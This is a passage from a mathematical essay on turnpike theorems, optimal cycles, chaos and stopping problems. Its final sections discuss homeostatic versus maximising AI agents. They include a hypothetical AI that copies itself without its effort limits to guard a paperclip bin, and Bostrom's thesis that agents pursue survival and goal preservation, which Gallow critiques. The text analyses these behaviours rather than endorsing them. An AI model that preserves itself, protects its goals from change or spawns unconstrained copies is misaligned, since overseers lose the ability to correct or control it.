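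They also describe a simple strategy that does nearly as well: move to the steady state in one unit of time, stay there, and leave one unit before the end. Its cost here is about 2.63 for any horizon longer than 2. They compare this pattern to a flight, in which the pilot is busy at take-off and landing and the cruise in between is nearly stationary.

The required end state has almost no influence on what the planner does at the start. If T is 20 and the state has to finish at 100 instead of 1, the best control at time 0 changes by less than one part in a million. *The turnpike property in nonlinear optimal control* (2019) makes the general point that the start and end conditions hardly matter outside thin layers at the two ends of the horizon. Early in the plan, the state heads for 0 because of the running cost at each moment, not because of where the plan finishes.

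### A budget for time spent elsewhere

Most real systems aren't linear. Faulwasser and Grüne present a proof that works without linearity, using a property called *strict dissipativity*. For a system that moves in steps, it requires a function S of the state such that every permitted step satisfies

S(next state) ≤ S(x) + [ ℓ(x, u) − ℓ(x̄, ū) ] − α(‖x − x̄‖)

Here ℓ is the cost of a step, so the square bracket is the *excess cost*, or how much more this step costs than one at the steady state. α is zero at the steady state and increases with distance from it. Grüne (2021), in *Dissipativity and optimal control*, interprets S as energy stored in the system. The excess cost supplies energy, and some of it is lost whenever the state is not x̄. The excess cost can be negative for a while, as when a forest owner fells more than grows back, but this uses up stored energy. S needs a lower limit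 because otherwise the planner could draw on it forever.

Suppose the planner could move to the steady state and stay there for a total excess cost of at most 30, however long the horizon. The best plan does at least as well, so its total excess cost is also at most 30. Suppose also that the store can supply at most 20 over the whole plan. The leaks then total at most 50. If every step spent far from the steady state leaks at least 0.5, there can be at most 100 such steps. The best plan of 1,000 steps must therefore spend at least 90 per cent of them near the steady state, and the best plan of a million steps at least 99.99 per cent.

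*On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (Faulwasser, Korda and colleagues, 2015) gives (K_S + K_F)/α(ε) as the general continuous-time bound on the time spent far from the steady state. Here K_F is the limit on the excess cost, K_S is the limit on the change in the store, and ε is the distance beyond which a state counts as far. The horizon does not appear in the formula.

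This bound would allow the 100 distant steps to fall anywhere in the plan, but Grüne explains why they hardly ever fall in the middle. Leaving the steady state and returning has a higher cost than staying, provided that small differences in the state near x̄ make only small differences to the best achievable cost. Leaving without returning can lower the cost, but this can only happen at the end of the plan.

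The proof is simple because strict dissipativity already implies most of the result. Under this condition, no way of running the system, whether constant or changing, has a lower long-run average cost than the best steady state. Faulwasser and colleagues also prove a converse: if a problem has the turnpike property, then the steady state is unbeatable in this sense. So a long horizon leads to rest only if rest is already the best policy on average. The long horizon gives the planner enough time at rest to make up for the cost of getting there.

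The theorems also rest on different premises from the argument's. The problems above have no disturbances to foresee or remove, and the future is perfectly predictable from the start. Control theorists later proved results for problems with randomness. *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) credits Sun, Wang and Yong with the first rigorous ones for linear-quadratic problems, though economists had already proved the property for many particular models with randomness. In problems with randomness, the probability of each state can stay constant while the state itself keeps changing.

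Discounting makes it harder to rule out plans that stay away from the steady state. Suppose a plan stays far from it forever and leaks 0.5 at every step. Without discounting, the plan uses up a budget of 50 after 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, its discounted leaks add up to only 10, so the same budget no longer rules it out. Economists who first proved turnpike theorems with discounting for economies with many goods, in 1976, therefore had to assume a discount factor close enough to 1. The planner in these theorems must be patient as well as far-sighted, like the manager in premise 2.

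### What happens near the end

A planner with a finite horizon may leave the steady state near the end even if nothing requires it. In one of Grüne's examples, an investor puts x into a company and gets back 5x^0.34 after one period, which she divides between consumption and new investment. She wants to maximize the sum of the logarithms of her consumption in each period. Over a long horizon, she keeps her investment near 2.23 most of the time. But anything still invested after the last period is worthless to her, so she reduces her investment as the end approaches. If she had 2.23 invested with one period left, she could consume about 6.6 that one time by investing nothing more, compared with 4.3 if she kept the investment going.

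Faulwasser and Grüne find the same thing in a fishery model. The fish stock can grow to a natural limit of 5, and in the best steady state it is 2.75. Toward the end of the horizon, the planner fishes at the maximum rate because the remaining fish have no value in the model. The planner also leaves the steady state in two other versions of the model, in one because the final stock earns a reward and in the other because the final stock has to be 3.

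In another of Grüne's examples, the turnpike exists only because the state must stay between −2 and 2. The state x doubles at every step unless the control u corrects it, so the next state is 2x + u, and the cost of a step is u². The planner keeps the state near 0, where very small corrections are enough, and stops correcting a few steps before the end, when the state no longer has time to cross the limit. Without the limit, the best plan is never to correct the state. Unless it starts at 0, the state then keeps doubling without bound, and there is no turnpike.

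An endless plan has no final steps in which to leave the steady state. For systems that move in steps, Faulwasser and Grüne point out that the infinite-horizon version of the property means every optimal path converges to the steady state. Under suitable conditions, a problem has this version exactly when it has the finite-horizon version in a form that also covers nearly optimal plans. In this case, the strongest reading of the argument's conclusion is correct. But premise 1 covers only finite plans, and each of those may leave the steady state near its end.

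The outcome then depends on whether the agent carries out its plan to the end or keeps making new ones. Engineers often keep making new ones, using a method called *model predictive control*. They compute a plan, carry out only its first part, and then compute another from the system's current state. In the doubling example, every plan ends with the state at the limit of 2, but the actual state stays close to 0, and longer plans keep it closer. This is because each new plan postpones the departure from the steady state. The manager who could sell her reservoir also kept postponing the last step of her plan, but she lost everything as a result.

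### The best state that can last

The steady state in these theorems is the one with the lowest running cost, which may not be the one the planner wants most. Suppose the state decays toward 0 by itself and the control pushes it up, as a heater does in a cold house, so that ẋ = −x + u. The planner's target is x = 1, and the running cost per unit of time is (x − 1)² + u². Keeping x steady requires u = x. The running cost is therefore 1 at the target, all from control, and also 1 at x = 0, all from missing the target. The steady state with the lowest running cost is x = 0.5, where it is 0.5.

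Over a long horizon, the planner keeps the state near 0.5. It could reach 1 at any time. A longer horizon would not bring the state any closer to 1, but a smaller penalty on control would. If the planner minimised (x − 1)² + 0.01u², the state would settle at about 0.99. Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow recognised this gap in 1958, when they called the best intermediate mix of capital temporarily optimal "even if it is not the desired one". In problems like this one, the state that the agent's aims favour in premise 4 can only mean the state they favour after counting the control needed to stay there. An observer who took the resting place to be the agent's target would put the target near 0.5 instead of at 1.

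A turnpike can also apply to only part of the state. Trélat and Zuazua give the example of a runner who wants to finish a 1,500-metre race with the best balance of time and effort. The runner's speed is nearly constant except at the start and finish, but their position changes throughout the race.

### Several steady states

Trélat and Zuazua's main theorem for nonlinear systems is local. Under conditions similar to those of the linear case, there is a plan that stays close to a given steady state and is better than any other nearby plan. A plan that goes elsewhere may be better still. They note that strict dissipativity across the whole range of states would help to rule this out, but that it is a very strong assumption and nearly impossible to check in practical examples.

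One of their examples has a single number for the state:

ẋ = 4x − 1.0226x³ + u, with running cost (x − 1)² + u²

They chose the coefficient of x³ (rounded here) so that two steady states, at about 0.059 and 1.961, tie for the lowest cost. A planner with a horizon of 2 has to finish at x = 1. The best plan stays near 0.059 if the state starts below a threshold between 1.16 and 1.17, and near 1.961 if it starts above. Each start has a turnpike, but not the same one, so inferring one final condition for the world would be another case of the quantifier shift.

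The length of the horizon can also determine which steady state the planner settles near. The same system has a third steady state at about −1.925, which is better than its immediate neighbours, but its cost per unit of time is roughly nine times that of the best two. Trélat and Zuazua computed the best plans from a start at −2, with no condition on the final state. For horizons up to about 2.3, the planner stays near −1.925, because moving to a better steady state would add more cost than it saved. For slightly longer horizons, the planner moves to 0.059, so extrapolating from the short plans would give the wrong steady state.

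In another of their examples, a longer horizon leads away from rest. The state is a point in a plane, and when the control is zero it circles the origin at constant speed. The unique best steady state is near the origin and has a cost of 0.5 per unit of time. Further out, the point can move around a circle of radius 3 at zero cost. Trélat and Zuazua compared two plans with a horizon of 100 and the same start and end points. The total cost was 52.4 for the plan that stays near the steady state and 45.7 for the plan that moves out to the circle, goes round it repeatedly, and comes back at the end.

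Nearly all of the second plan's cost comes from the journeys out and back, whereas most of the first plan's cost comes from staying in place. On these figures, with a horizon of 50, the steady state would cost about 27 and the circle about 46. With a horizon of 1,000, the steady state would cost over 500, and the circle would still cost about 46. A planner that could see only 50 units ahead would therefore do better to come to rest, but one that could see 1,000 ahead should keep moving for almost the whole time.

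## Optimal plans that never settle

The turnpike theorems apply when time spent away from the best steady state always causes some loss. Without that loss, an agent with an endless horizon, a fixed goal and a perfect model of its world may alternate between two states forever. Even with it, an impatient agent's best plan may cycle or look random. Some very patient agents have no best plan.

### Bread and wine

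Suppose a household has one unit of labour each year. It spends part of it baking bread to eat that year and the rest pressing grapes, which become wine the year after. Call this year's wine x and the labour that goes into next year's wine y, so that this year's bread is 1 − y. The household's enjoyment is √(x(1 − y)). Starting with x₀ of wine, it chooses x₁, x₂ and so on to maximise

√(x₀(1 − x₁)) + δ√(x₁(1 − x₂)) + δ²√(x₂(1 − x₃)) + …

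where δ is the discount factor (economists use this letter more often than γ). Martin Weitzman devised the model, and Samuelson published it in 1973.

Suppose the household's stock of wine alternates between a and b. If it puts slightly more labour into grapes in a year that starts with a, it loses some bread now and gains some wine next year. In an optimal plan, the loss and the discounted gain must balance:

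½√(a/(1 − b)) = δ · ½√((1 − a)/b)

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

ab = δ²(1 − a)(1 − b)

Swapping a and b doesn't change this condition, so if it holds in one year, it holds in every year. The steady state is the special case where a = b, which gives δ/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the steady state is about 0.474. But a household that starts at 0.2 alternates forever between 0.2 and about 0.764. Its enjoyment is 0.22 in the poor years and 0.78 in the rich ones, with a discounted total of 4.847. Moving to the steady state at once and staying there would give a total of 4.818.

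The balance condition shows only that small changes don't help. To show that no other plan does better, we put a ceiling on each year's enjoyment. For any positive number k, √(x(1 − y)) is at most ½[kx + (1 − y)/k], with equality when (1 − y)/x = k². For the years that start with 0.2 in the alternating plan, we choose the k that gives equality in that plan, which is about 1.086. For the other years, the same method gives about 1.023. The product of these two numbers is exactly 1/δ, so every stock after the first cancels out when we add up the discounted ceilings. Their total is therefore 4.847 for every plan that starts at 0.2. No plan can exceed this total, and the alternating plan reaches it.

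The same thing happens for every δ below 1 and every start between 0 and 1 except the steady state. A more patient household still cycles: with δ = 0.99, it alternates between 0.2 and 0.797, a slightly wider swing than before. The cycle also depends on where the household starts. With δ = 0.9, a start at 0.3 gives a cycle between 0.3 and 0.654. The effect of the first year's stock therefore never fades, and paths from different starts don't approach a common attractor.

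The missing assumption is *strict concavity*. A reward function is strictly concave if the average of any two different choices gives a higher reward than the average of their rewards. In this model, doubling both the wine and the bread exactly doubles the enjoyment, so the household loses nothing by having a feast one year and a famine the next, as long as it keeps the two in the right proportions. Without discounting, a household that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 has an average enjoyment of 0.5, the same as in the steady state. In terms of strict dissipativity, nothing leaks from the store while the household is away from the steady state, so it can stay away indefinitely.

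### A critical level of patience

Tapan Mitra and Kazuo Nishimura studied strictly concave variants of this model in 2001. They found that all optimal paths converge to the steady state when the discount factor is above a critical value. When it is below that value, optimal paths cycle unless they start exactly at the steady state.

For example, suppose the household's enjoyment is x^0.55 (1 − y)^0.44. The exponents add up to 0.99, so doubling both the wine and the bread slightly less than doubles the enjoyment. Near the steady state, the optimal stock still moves from one side to the other each year. With δ = 0.9, its distance from the steady state shrinks by about 19 per cent a year and falls to a hundredth of its original size in 22 years. With δ = 0.5, the distance grows by about 11 per cent a year at first, and the household ends up alternating. The switch from shrinking to growing happens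 as δ falls below 2/3.

The endless cycles at every level of patience therefore depend on an assumption that must hold exactly, and a small amount of curvature removes them for a patient household. But the critical discount factor varies between problems. *Competitive equilibrium cycles for small discounting in discrete-time two-sector optimal growth models* (Venditti, 2019) gives conditions under which two-period cycles appear and this critical value can be arbitrarily close to 1. We therefore can't tell whether an agent will settle just from knowing that it is patient and that its rewards are strictly concave.

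### Reward functions that make chaos optimal

A path is *chaotic*, roughly, if an exact rule produces it but small differences in the starting point grow until the paths are unrelated. A standard example is the rule that takes a stock x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). Stocks that start at 0.300 and 0.301 are at about 0.45 and 0.72 after eight periods.

A rational planner can choose a path that never settles. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, showed how to take any twice differentiable map and construct an optimal growth problem that has it as the optimal policy, provided that the discount factor is small enough.

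A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a planner has a discount factor of 0.03 and that moving from stock x to stock y earns

u(x, y) = −4.5x² + 0.135y² − ½[y − 4x(1 − x)]²

If the best total obtainable from x is V(x) = −4.5x², the planner should choose y to maximise u(x, y) + 0.03V(y). Since 0.03 × 4.5 is 0.135, the two y² terms cancel, leaving −4.5x² − ½[y − 4x(1 − x)]². This is largest when y = 4x(1 − x), where it equals −4.5x², which confirms the assumed formula for V. The reward function is strictly concave for all stocks between 0 and 1, so each starting stock has only one optimal plan, and that plan follows the chaotic rule.

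The method is to write the desired rule into the reward and then add enough curvature to make the whole function concave. The term 0.135y² is convex and grows with the discount factor, so the reward function in this example stops being strictly concave at a discount factor of 0.04. The theorem shows that chaos is compatible with rational planning over an endless horizon, but not that ordinary aims lead to chaos. A planner with a discount factor of 0.03 is also extremely impatient.

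How impatient this makes the planner depends on the length of a period. A discount factor of 0.25 is extreme if a period is a year. If a period is a thirty-year generation, it corresponds to about 0.955 a year, which is within the range economists commonly use.

### How far patience limits chaos

*Some notes on discount factor restrictions for dynamic optimization problems* (Sorger, 2008) surveys how the discount factor restricts optimal paths when the state is a single number. One result is that if a rule never multiplies the gap between two stocks by more than L in one period, then for every discount factor up to 1/L², it is the optimal policy of some concave problem. The rule 4x(1 − x) multiplies gaps by up to 4, so a discount factor of 1/16 is low enough for it to be optimal in some concave problem.

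Other results give upper limits using *topological entropy*, which measures how fast the number of paths an observer can tell apart grows over time. The observer's measurements have limited precision, so two different stocks may look the same today and become distinguishable only later. If the number of distinguishable paths doubles every period, the entropy is ln 2. Sorger proves that, if the value function is smooth enough, the entropy of an optimal policy is at most −½ ln δ.

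The proof compares the value of two nearby stocks. Because the value function V is concave, its graph lies below any line that touches it at one point, and the shortfall at a nearby point is roughly proportional to the squared distance. Sorger starts from the fact that, under every optimal policy, the shortfall between today's two stocks is at least δ times the shortfall between tomorrow's two, where δ is the discount factor. Over many periods, squared gaps can therefore grow by a factor of at most about 1/δ per period, and gaps themselves by at most 1/√δ. If δ is 0.25, gaps can double every period. If δ is 0.99, they can grow by only about half a per cent per period, and the number of distinguishable paths takes at least 138 periods to double.

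Three-period cycles have their own upper limit on the discount factor. They are important because a continuous rule on an interval that has a three-period cycle is chaotic for some starting points. *On the Least Upper Bound of Discount Factors* (2012) reports that researchers had found examples with discount factors of around 0.36, while Sorger's earlier work had ruled out anything above 0.5478. Mitra found the exact limit, (3 − √5)/2 or about 0.382, in 1996, and Nishimura and Makoto Yano found it independently the same year. *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model* (Deng, Khan and Mitra, 2020) works out exactly when three-period cycles occur in one two-sector economy, where the productivity of labour matters as well as the discount factor.

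| Optimal path | Discount factors that allow it in some concave problem |
|---|---|
| Two-period cycle | Any below 1 |
| Three-period cycle | Below about 0.382 |
| Chaos in which distinguishable paths double every period | At most 0.25, if the value function is smooth |
| Chaos of some degree | Any below 1 |

Four-period cycles come in four kinds, which differ in the order in which the path visits the higher and lower levels. Sorger shows that one kind is compatible with any discount factor below 1, while the other three require even less patience than a three-period cycle. The reservoir's yearly sequence of 10, 20, 15 and 5 units is one of those three. Without seasons, the best next level would depend only on the present one, and any continuous rule that visited these levels in this order would multiply the number of distinguishable paths by at least 1 + √2, or about 2.4, per period. By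 the entropy limit, such a rule could be optimal only with a discount factor of about 0.17 or less. A patient manager can have good reason to follow this cycle, but only because something outside the reservoir, such as the seasonal inflow, keeps changing.

### Why no level of patience is enough for every problem

The last row of the table may seem to contradict the turnpike theorems with discounting, which guarantee convergence if the discount factor is close enough to 1. In fact, the two results put their quantifiers in a different order:

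- For every suitably well-behaved, strictly concave problem, there is a level of patience above which all optimal paths converge.
- For every level of patience below 1, there is a concave problem whose optimal paths are chaotic.

Both statements are true because the level of patience required in the first depends on the household's rewards and technology. If we keep these fixed and make the household patient enough, it settles. If we instead fix its discount factor at 0.99, we can still find rewards and technology that keep it from settling.

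A *tent map* multiplies the distance from a stock to the nearer end of the interval from 0 to 1 by a fixed number, and it is chaotic whenever this number is between 1 and 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, Sorger's first result covers any rule that multiplies the gap between two stocks by at most 1/√0.99, or about 1.00504. A tent map with the number 1.005 is therefore the optimal policy of some concave problem. For a discount factor even closer to 1, a number closer to 1 works, so optimal plans can still be chaotic, although the chaos becomes weaker as patience increases.

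The first examples of optimal chaos all involved very heavy discounting. This fitted the intuition from the turnpike theorems that patience makes behaviour simpler. Nishimura, Sorger and Yano (2000), in *Ergodic Chaos in Optimal Growth Models with Low Discount Rates*, explain that any given complicated rule can be optimal only up to some limit on the discount factor. But they point out that this doesn't rule out chaos at arbitrarily low levels of impatience, since the rule can change with the discount factor.

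The argument from foresight works only if a single level of patience makes every agent settle, which is a stronger claim than either of the two statements. Inferring this claim from the first statement is another quantifier shift, and the second statement shows that the claim is false. Extending the horizon doesn't help, because every planner in these examples already has an infinite one.

In the example with a discount factor of 0.03, the planner can calculate every future stock from today's exact value, so only one future is possible. Because the path is chaotic, an observer who can measure the stock only to three decimal places will lose track of it within a dozen or so periods. In this case, the planner's foresight doesn't make the world look as though it is moving toward an end.

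### Turnpikes that are cycles

A plan's turnpike can also move. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, a fixed policy is in general guaranteed only to end in a cycle, which may be a steady state (a cycle of length one). For example, a reservoir model with four storage levels and four seasons has 16 combinations. Within 16 steps, the reservoir under any fixed policy must return to a combination it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same sequence.

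Trélat and Zhang (2018), in *Integral and measure-turnpike properties for infinite-dimensional optimal control systems*, prove a turnpike theorem in which a whole set of states takes the place of the single steady state. The set may be a closed loop that the system travels around. Their theorem has four main conditions, which we can state for a manager and her seasonal cycle:

1. From any point on the cycle, she can achieve the lowest long-run average cost that is possible from anywhere.
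2. Once on the cycle, she can stay on it, and doing so is optimal.
3. She can reach the cycle from her starting point, and her required end point from the cycle, within a time that doesn't depend on the horizon.
4. Time spent away from the cycle raises the average cost, and larger distances raise it more.

The proof resembles the one for a steady state. Her best plan must do at least as well as a plan that moves to the cycle, follows it and leaves just in time. By the fourth condition, her best plan therefore can't spend a large share of its time far from the cycle.

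The theorem guarantees that the average distance from the cycle tends to zero as the horizon grows, but it sets no fixed limit on the total time spent far away, which may keep increasing. For example, it would allow 100 days far from the cycle in a plan of 10,000 days and 1,000 in a plan of a million.

Seasons can produce periodic turnpikes, but problems without seasons can have them too. In Trélat and Zuazua's example, the point did better by circling at radius 3 than by staying near its best steady state. These examples drop the assumption that some steady state is at least as good, on average, as every way of moving. Trélat and Zhang know of very few examples in the literature of turnpikes that fall between a single point and a periodic path.

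Part of the argument from foresight still holds when the turnpike is periodic. Agents that start in different places may end up following the same long-run pattern, and an observer may be able to predict it. But the pattern cycles through many states, and none of them needs to be more of a goal than the others.

### When waiting is always better

The planners so far have all had a best plan. Sorger's standard assumptions guarantee one when the stock stays within a bounded interval. These assumptions are that the possible moves form a closed, convex set, the reward is continuous and concave, and the discount factor is strictly below 1. Without discounting, there may be no best plan, as with the manager who kept waiting for a higher price for her reservoir.

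Suppose an agent can stop on any day n and receive a reward of n/(n + 1), but receives nothing if it never stops. The reward is 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9, and 0.99 on day 99. If the agent looks ten days ahead and makes a new plan every morning, it keeps postponing, as the manager did. On day 1 it plans to stop on day 11, for a reward of about 0.917, and on day 2 it plans to stop on day 12. It never stops, so it receives nothing. The same happens with a horizon of a thousand days.

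The agent ranks never stopping below every other outcome, though to an observer it may seem to want to wait. Premise 4 says that the future ends in the state that the agent's aims favour. It fails here about as badly as it could, even though the agent understands its situation perfectly and its aim never changes.

Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of ideal learning agents, similarly remarked that immortal agents are lazy. If an agent has unlimited time and doesn't discount future rewards, it can delay earning a reward by any finite amount of time and lose nothing. The philosopher John Pollock posed a similar puzzle about an immortal person with a bottle of wine that gets better every day. On any given day she should wait, because the wine will be better tomorrow, but if she waits every day, she will never drink it.

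Discounting removes the puzzle by giving the stopping problem a best day to stop. That day is day 3 with a discount factor of 0.9, day 31 with 0.999, and day 316 with 0.99999, and an agent that replans each morning does stop on it. However, the best day gets later without limit as the agent becomes more patient, so patience has the opposite effect from the one it has in the turnpike theorems. Discounting also changes the problem, since the wine's owner may not care when she drinks it.

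The agent could instead settle for a wine that is good enough. If it stops as soon as it can get 0.99, it stops on day 99, although it would have done better with a higher threshold. It could also commit itself to its first plan and stop on day 11, but it would then have to ignore a better offer that day. Or it could stop each day with a probability of 1 per cent. It would then almost certainly stop eventually, and would receive about 0.963 on average. A smaller probability would give a higher average, but a probability of zero would give nothing. These remedies all avoid the worst outcome, but none of them is the best plan, because no best plan exists. They also give the agent an end point that its original aim didn't determine.

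Economists have met the same problem in the theory of saving. If people care about the future as much as the present and interest is positive, consuming less now always allows them to consume more later. Pavel Potužák discusses Ludwig von Mises's claim that such people would never consume. With an infinite horizon, they should postpone every unit of present consumption to the remote future. But Potužák points out that people would then save almost all their income and accumulate capital without limit. If additional capital is less and less productive, a positive interest rate can't last. A whole society that keeps saving therefore reduces the return on waiting, which the wine's owner doesn't do.

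### Aims without a resting state

Even when an optimal plan exists, it may lead to endless growth. Suppose an investor has wealth w, spends part of it each year, and earns 5 per cent on the rest. She maximises the discounted sum of the logarithms of her spending, with discount factor δ. Her best policy is to spend the fraction 1 − δ of her wealth every year, so next year's wealth is 1.05δw. If δ is 0.95, her wealth shrinks by 0.25 per cent a year. If δ is 0.99, it grows by almost 4 per cent a year and doubles about every 18 years, without limit. It stays constant only if δ is 1/1.05, about 0.952.

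The missing assumption is *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of capital adds less than the one before. Grüne's investor, who kept her investment near 2.23, faced diminishing returns, which gave her a level at which to stop. At a constant 5 per cent return there is no such level, and making the investor more patient turns slow decline into endless growth, even though she values only what she spends each year, not growth itself. She spends a fixed share of her wealth, so an observer who recorded only that share would think she had settled.

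Some agents do aim at growth, or at something else that rules out a resting state from the start. The earlier aim of delivering more water every year is one example, and discovery is another common one. Suppose a naturalist wants to find a new species every year. If the number of species is finite, she must eventually fail, and her aim does not favour the state her world is in when she does. A mathematician who wants a new theorem every year has no such limit. Her knowledge is part of the state of her world and grows with each theorem, so the same state never comes back, even if she proves theorems at a constant rate of one a year.

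The aim of making discoveries also conflicts with premise 1. The mathematician can plan how many hours to work, which problems to try and whom to ask for help. But if she could fully foresee the proof she will find in ten years, she would already have it, so she could not discover it later.

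## Acting early to make the future predictable

Under premise 2, a far-sighted agent finds it worthwhile to remove disturbances before they arise, which we can call *pre-stabilisation*. Under premise 3, each removal narrows the range of possible futures. Simple arithmetic helps show when these premises hold and when they fail.

### When prevention pays

Suppose a flood has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year and does 1 unit of damage, so the expected damage is 0.05 units a year. A dam that stops every flood costs 2 units to build and nothing to run. A manager who looks 30 years ahead without discounting expects 1.5 units of flood damage, so she doesn't build the dam. If she looks more than 40 years ahead, she builds it, because the expected damage exceeds 2 units.

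If she discounts future damage and looks ahead without limit, the expected damage adds up to 0.05/(1 − γ), counting the first year in full. The total exceeds 2 when her discount factor γ is above 0.975. At 0.98 it is 2.5, though it takes 80 years to reach 2. At 0.95 it is 1, so she will never build, however far ahead she looks.

Now suppose the only protection is a crew that costs 0.06 a year, which is more than the average yearly loss of 0.05 it would prevent. A longer horizon multiplies both amounts equally, so no horizon makes the crew worth hiring. She might still hire it if she dislikes large losses more than in proportion to their size, as people do when they buy insurance. A patient agent therefore removes the disturbances that a single payment can end but puts up with those that cost more to hold off than they destroy, so floods may continue in its world forever.

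Foresight can also be a reason to act late. If the price of the dam falls by 5 per cent a year, waiting saves 0.1 in the first year and adds only 0.05 in expected flood damage. A manager who doesn't discount should wait until the price drops below 1, which takes 14 years, even though the chance of a flood in that time is about a half. A manager with the same long horizon who didn't foresee the falling price would build at once.

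### Forecasting and damping

In an unstable system, the manager cannot leave a disturbance alone and still forecast it precisely for long. Suppose the error in her forecast of the water level doubles every two days. An initial error of one millionth of the full scale would grow about a millionfold in twenty doublings, so after 40 days it would be as large as the scale itself. Instruments a thousand times better would give her only about 20 more days. To forecast a year ahead, she would need to start with an error of about one part in 10⁵⁵.

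She can predict the level much better by controlling it. Let x be the level's distance from her target, as a share of the full scale. Without control, x doubles every two days, and a new shock changes it by up to 0.01. If she measures x every two days and moves the gates to subtract 1.5x, the next deviation is 2x − 1.5x plus the shock, or half of x plus the shock. A deviation that starts within 0.02 stays there, because half of 0.02 plus 0.01 is 0.02. She can now predict the level a century ahead to within 2 per cent of the scale, although she can't predict any of the shocks. Even if her gauge is wrong by up to 0.001, a thousand times the error that ruined her forecast after 40 days, the limit rises only from 0.02 to 0.023.

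An agent that wants to plan very far ahead may therefore have to control what it can't forecast. This is a good reason to accept premise 2 for unstable systems, but it counts against premise 3 if that premise is about the whole world, because damping makes the protected quantity predictable by moving the uncertainty somewhere else. To hold the level steady, the gates have to respond to every shock, so their movements are as unpredictable as the shocks. Similarly, a record of how hard the heater was working in Ashby's better water-bath would have shown a lot about the heat or cold outside, even though the bath's temperature record showed nothing about it.

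### Whether staying in balance means maximising

A manager who only wants to keep the level within a range aims to maintain a standing condition. In an online exchange in 2025, people interested in AI debated whether a capable agent with this kind of aim would become something more extreme. One participant contrasted two types of agent. The first has a single open-ended goal, such as making paperclips, and pursues money, factories and power without limit to further that goal. The second is *homeostatic*, which means it has several drives that each switch on when something runs low and switch off when there is enough. The participant saw no reason for agents to become more like the first type as they become more capable, and preferred to deal with the second because it is easier to tell when its drives will lead it to act against its partners.

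A critic asked whether a homeostatic agent acts to make a future loss of balance less likely. If so, the critic argued, it is really an unbounded maximiser, since it can always make the loss a little less likely still. If not, it won't be powerful, because being powerful means steering distant parts of the world toward a target. The first participant answered that an agent can act when the predicted risk is above some threshold and stop when it falls below. The participant added that reducing the risk would be only one drive among several, and asked what pressure would give it priority over the others.

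The first participant is right about agents that want each year to be safe enough, but the critic is right about agents that want to stay in balance forever, because their threshold applies to the whole future. Suppose the risk of losing balance is 5 per cent a year and each unit of effort halves it. An agent that minimises the risk never finishes. An agent that tolerates a risk of 1 per cent in any year stops after three units, however far ahead it looks. An agent that tolerates 1 per cent over its whole horizon needs 13 units for a thousand years and 23 for a million years, and for an endless future no constant yearly risk above zero is low enough.

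A related worry is that an agent that limits its efforts might create one that doesn't. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but slightly dislikes effort could copy itself, delete that dislike from the copy, and leave the copy to guard the bin as fiercely as possible. The reply was that the original has a reason not to do this, because it has other aims that the copy's fortifications might damage. This reply works only if the agent has other aims and they cover what its copy does.

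The participants also disagreed about competition. Some expected that the agents that try hardest to survive would crowd out the rest, while others thought that homeostatic agents would do well because they make better allies and trading partners. Both sides relied on analogies with people and companies, which do not settle the question.

### Means that serve most ends

Some disturbances may be worth removing regardless of an agent's final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. One of these things is survival, since an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. Another is keeping its goals unchanged, for the reason given in the finality argument.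 If the thesis is true, far-sighted agents with very different aims would start by making similar changes to the world.

Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would change its own goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. It might change a goal because others have preferences about what it wants, or because it already wants to become compassionate. It might also delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up more storage than it is ever likely to be worth. In all these cases, the agent judges the change by the goals it has before making it.

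The thesis combines a claim about what would be useful with a claim about what agents will do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that the second doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few of them try to become one, because trying takes time and is likely to fail. Similarly, the flood crew's protection is useful but not worth 0.06 a year.

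### Agents with random desires

To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown. Each *world*, or way things could turn out, gets a random number for how well it would satisfy her. Every world has the same expected number, and each number is equally likely to fall a given amount above or below it. The numbers are also independent of one another. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Rationality has a *bias* toward an act if the probability that she picks it from a menu of n acts is above 1/n, so with ten acts, a probability of 11 per cent is enough.

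For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Gallow proves that, in a one-off decision, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. So if Sia only has to decide whether to build a dam, her rationality gives us no reason to expect her to build it.

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to pick those that leave less to chance. If the numbers all follow the same normal distribution, an act is more likely to be the best one when the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes is larger. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, the second is an even gamble between two outcomes and the third is an even gamble among four. The sums are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and Sia picks the acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, the same figures as in Gallow's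 illustration. The bias arises because averaging several random numbers gives a middling result, while the best of three acts tends to have an extreme one.

The bias also has a limit. Even if the third act spread its chances over so many outcomes that its expected utility was always average, it would still be the best whenever the other two were both below average, which happens a quarter of the time. Gallow proves that, when the worlds are described in enough detail to include Sia's choice, each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best.

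The second bias is toward *preserving desires*. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that would certainly make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two outcomes by her present standards, and if she changes them, she gets the only outcome available. If the values she now assigns to these three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

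The third bias, toward acts that *allow more choices later*, has the same source. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, there is a 90 per cent chance that her favourite isn't the first one, so she will probably wait. This bias can be much larger than the first, but it doesn't make her wait forever, because she takes her favourite prize when it comes up.

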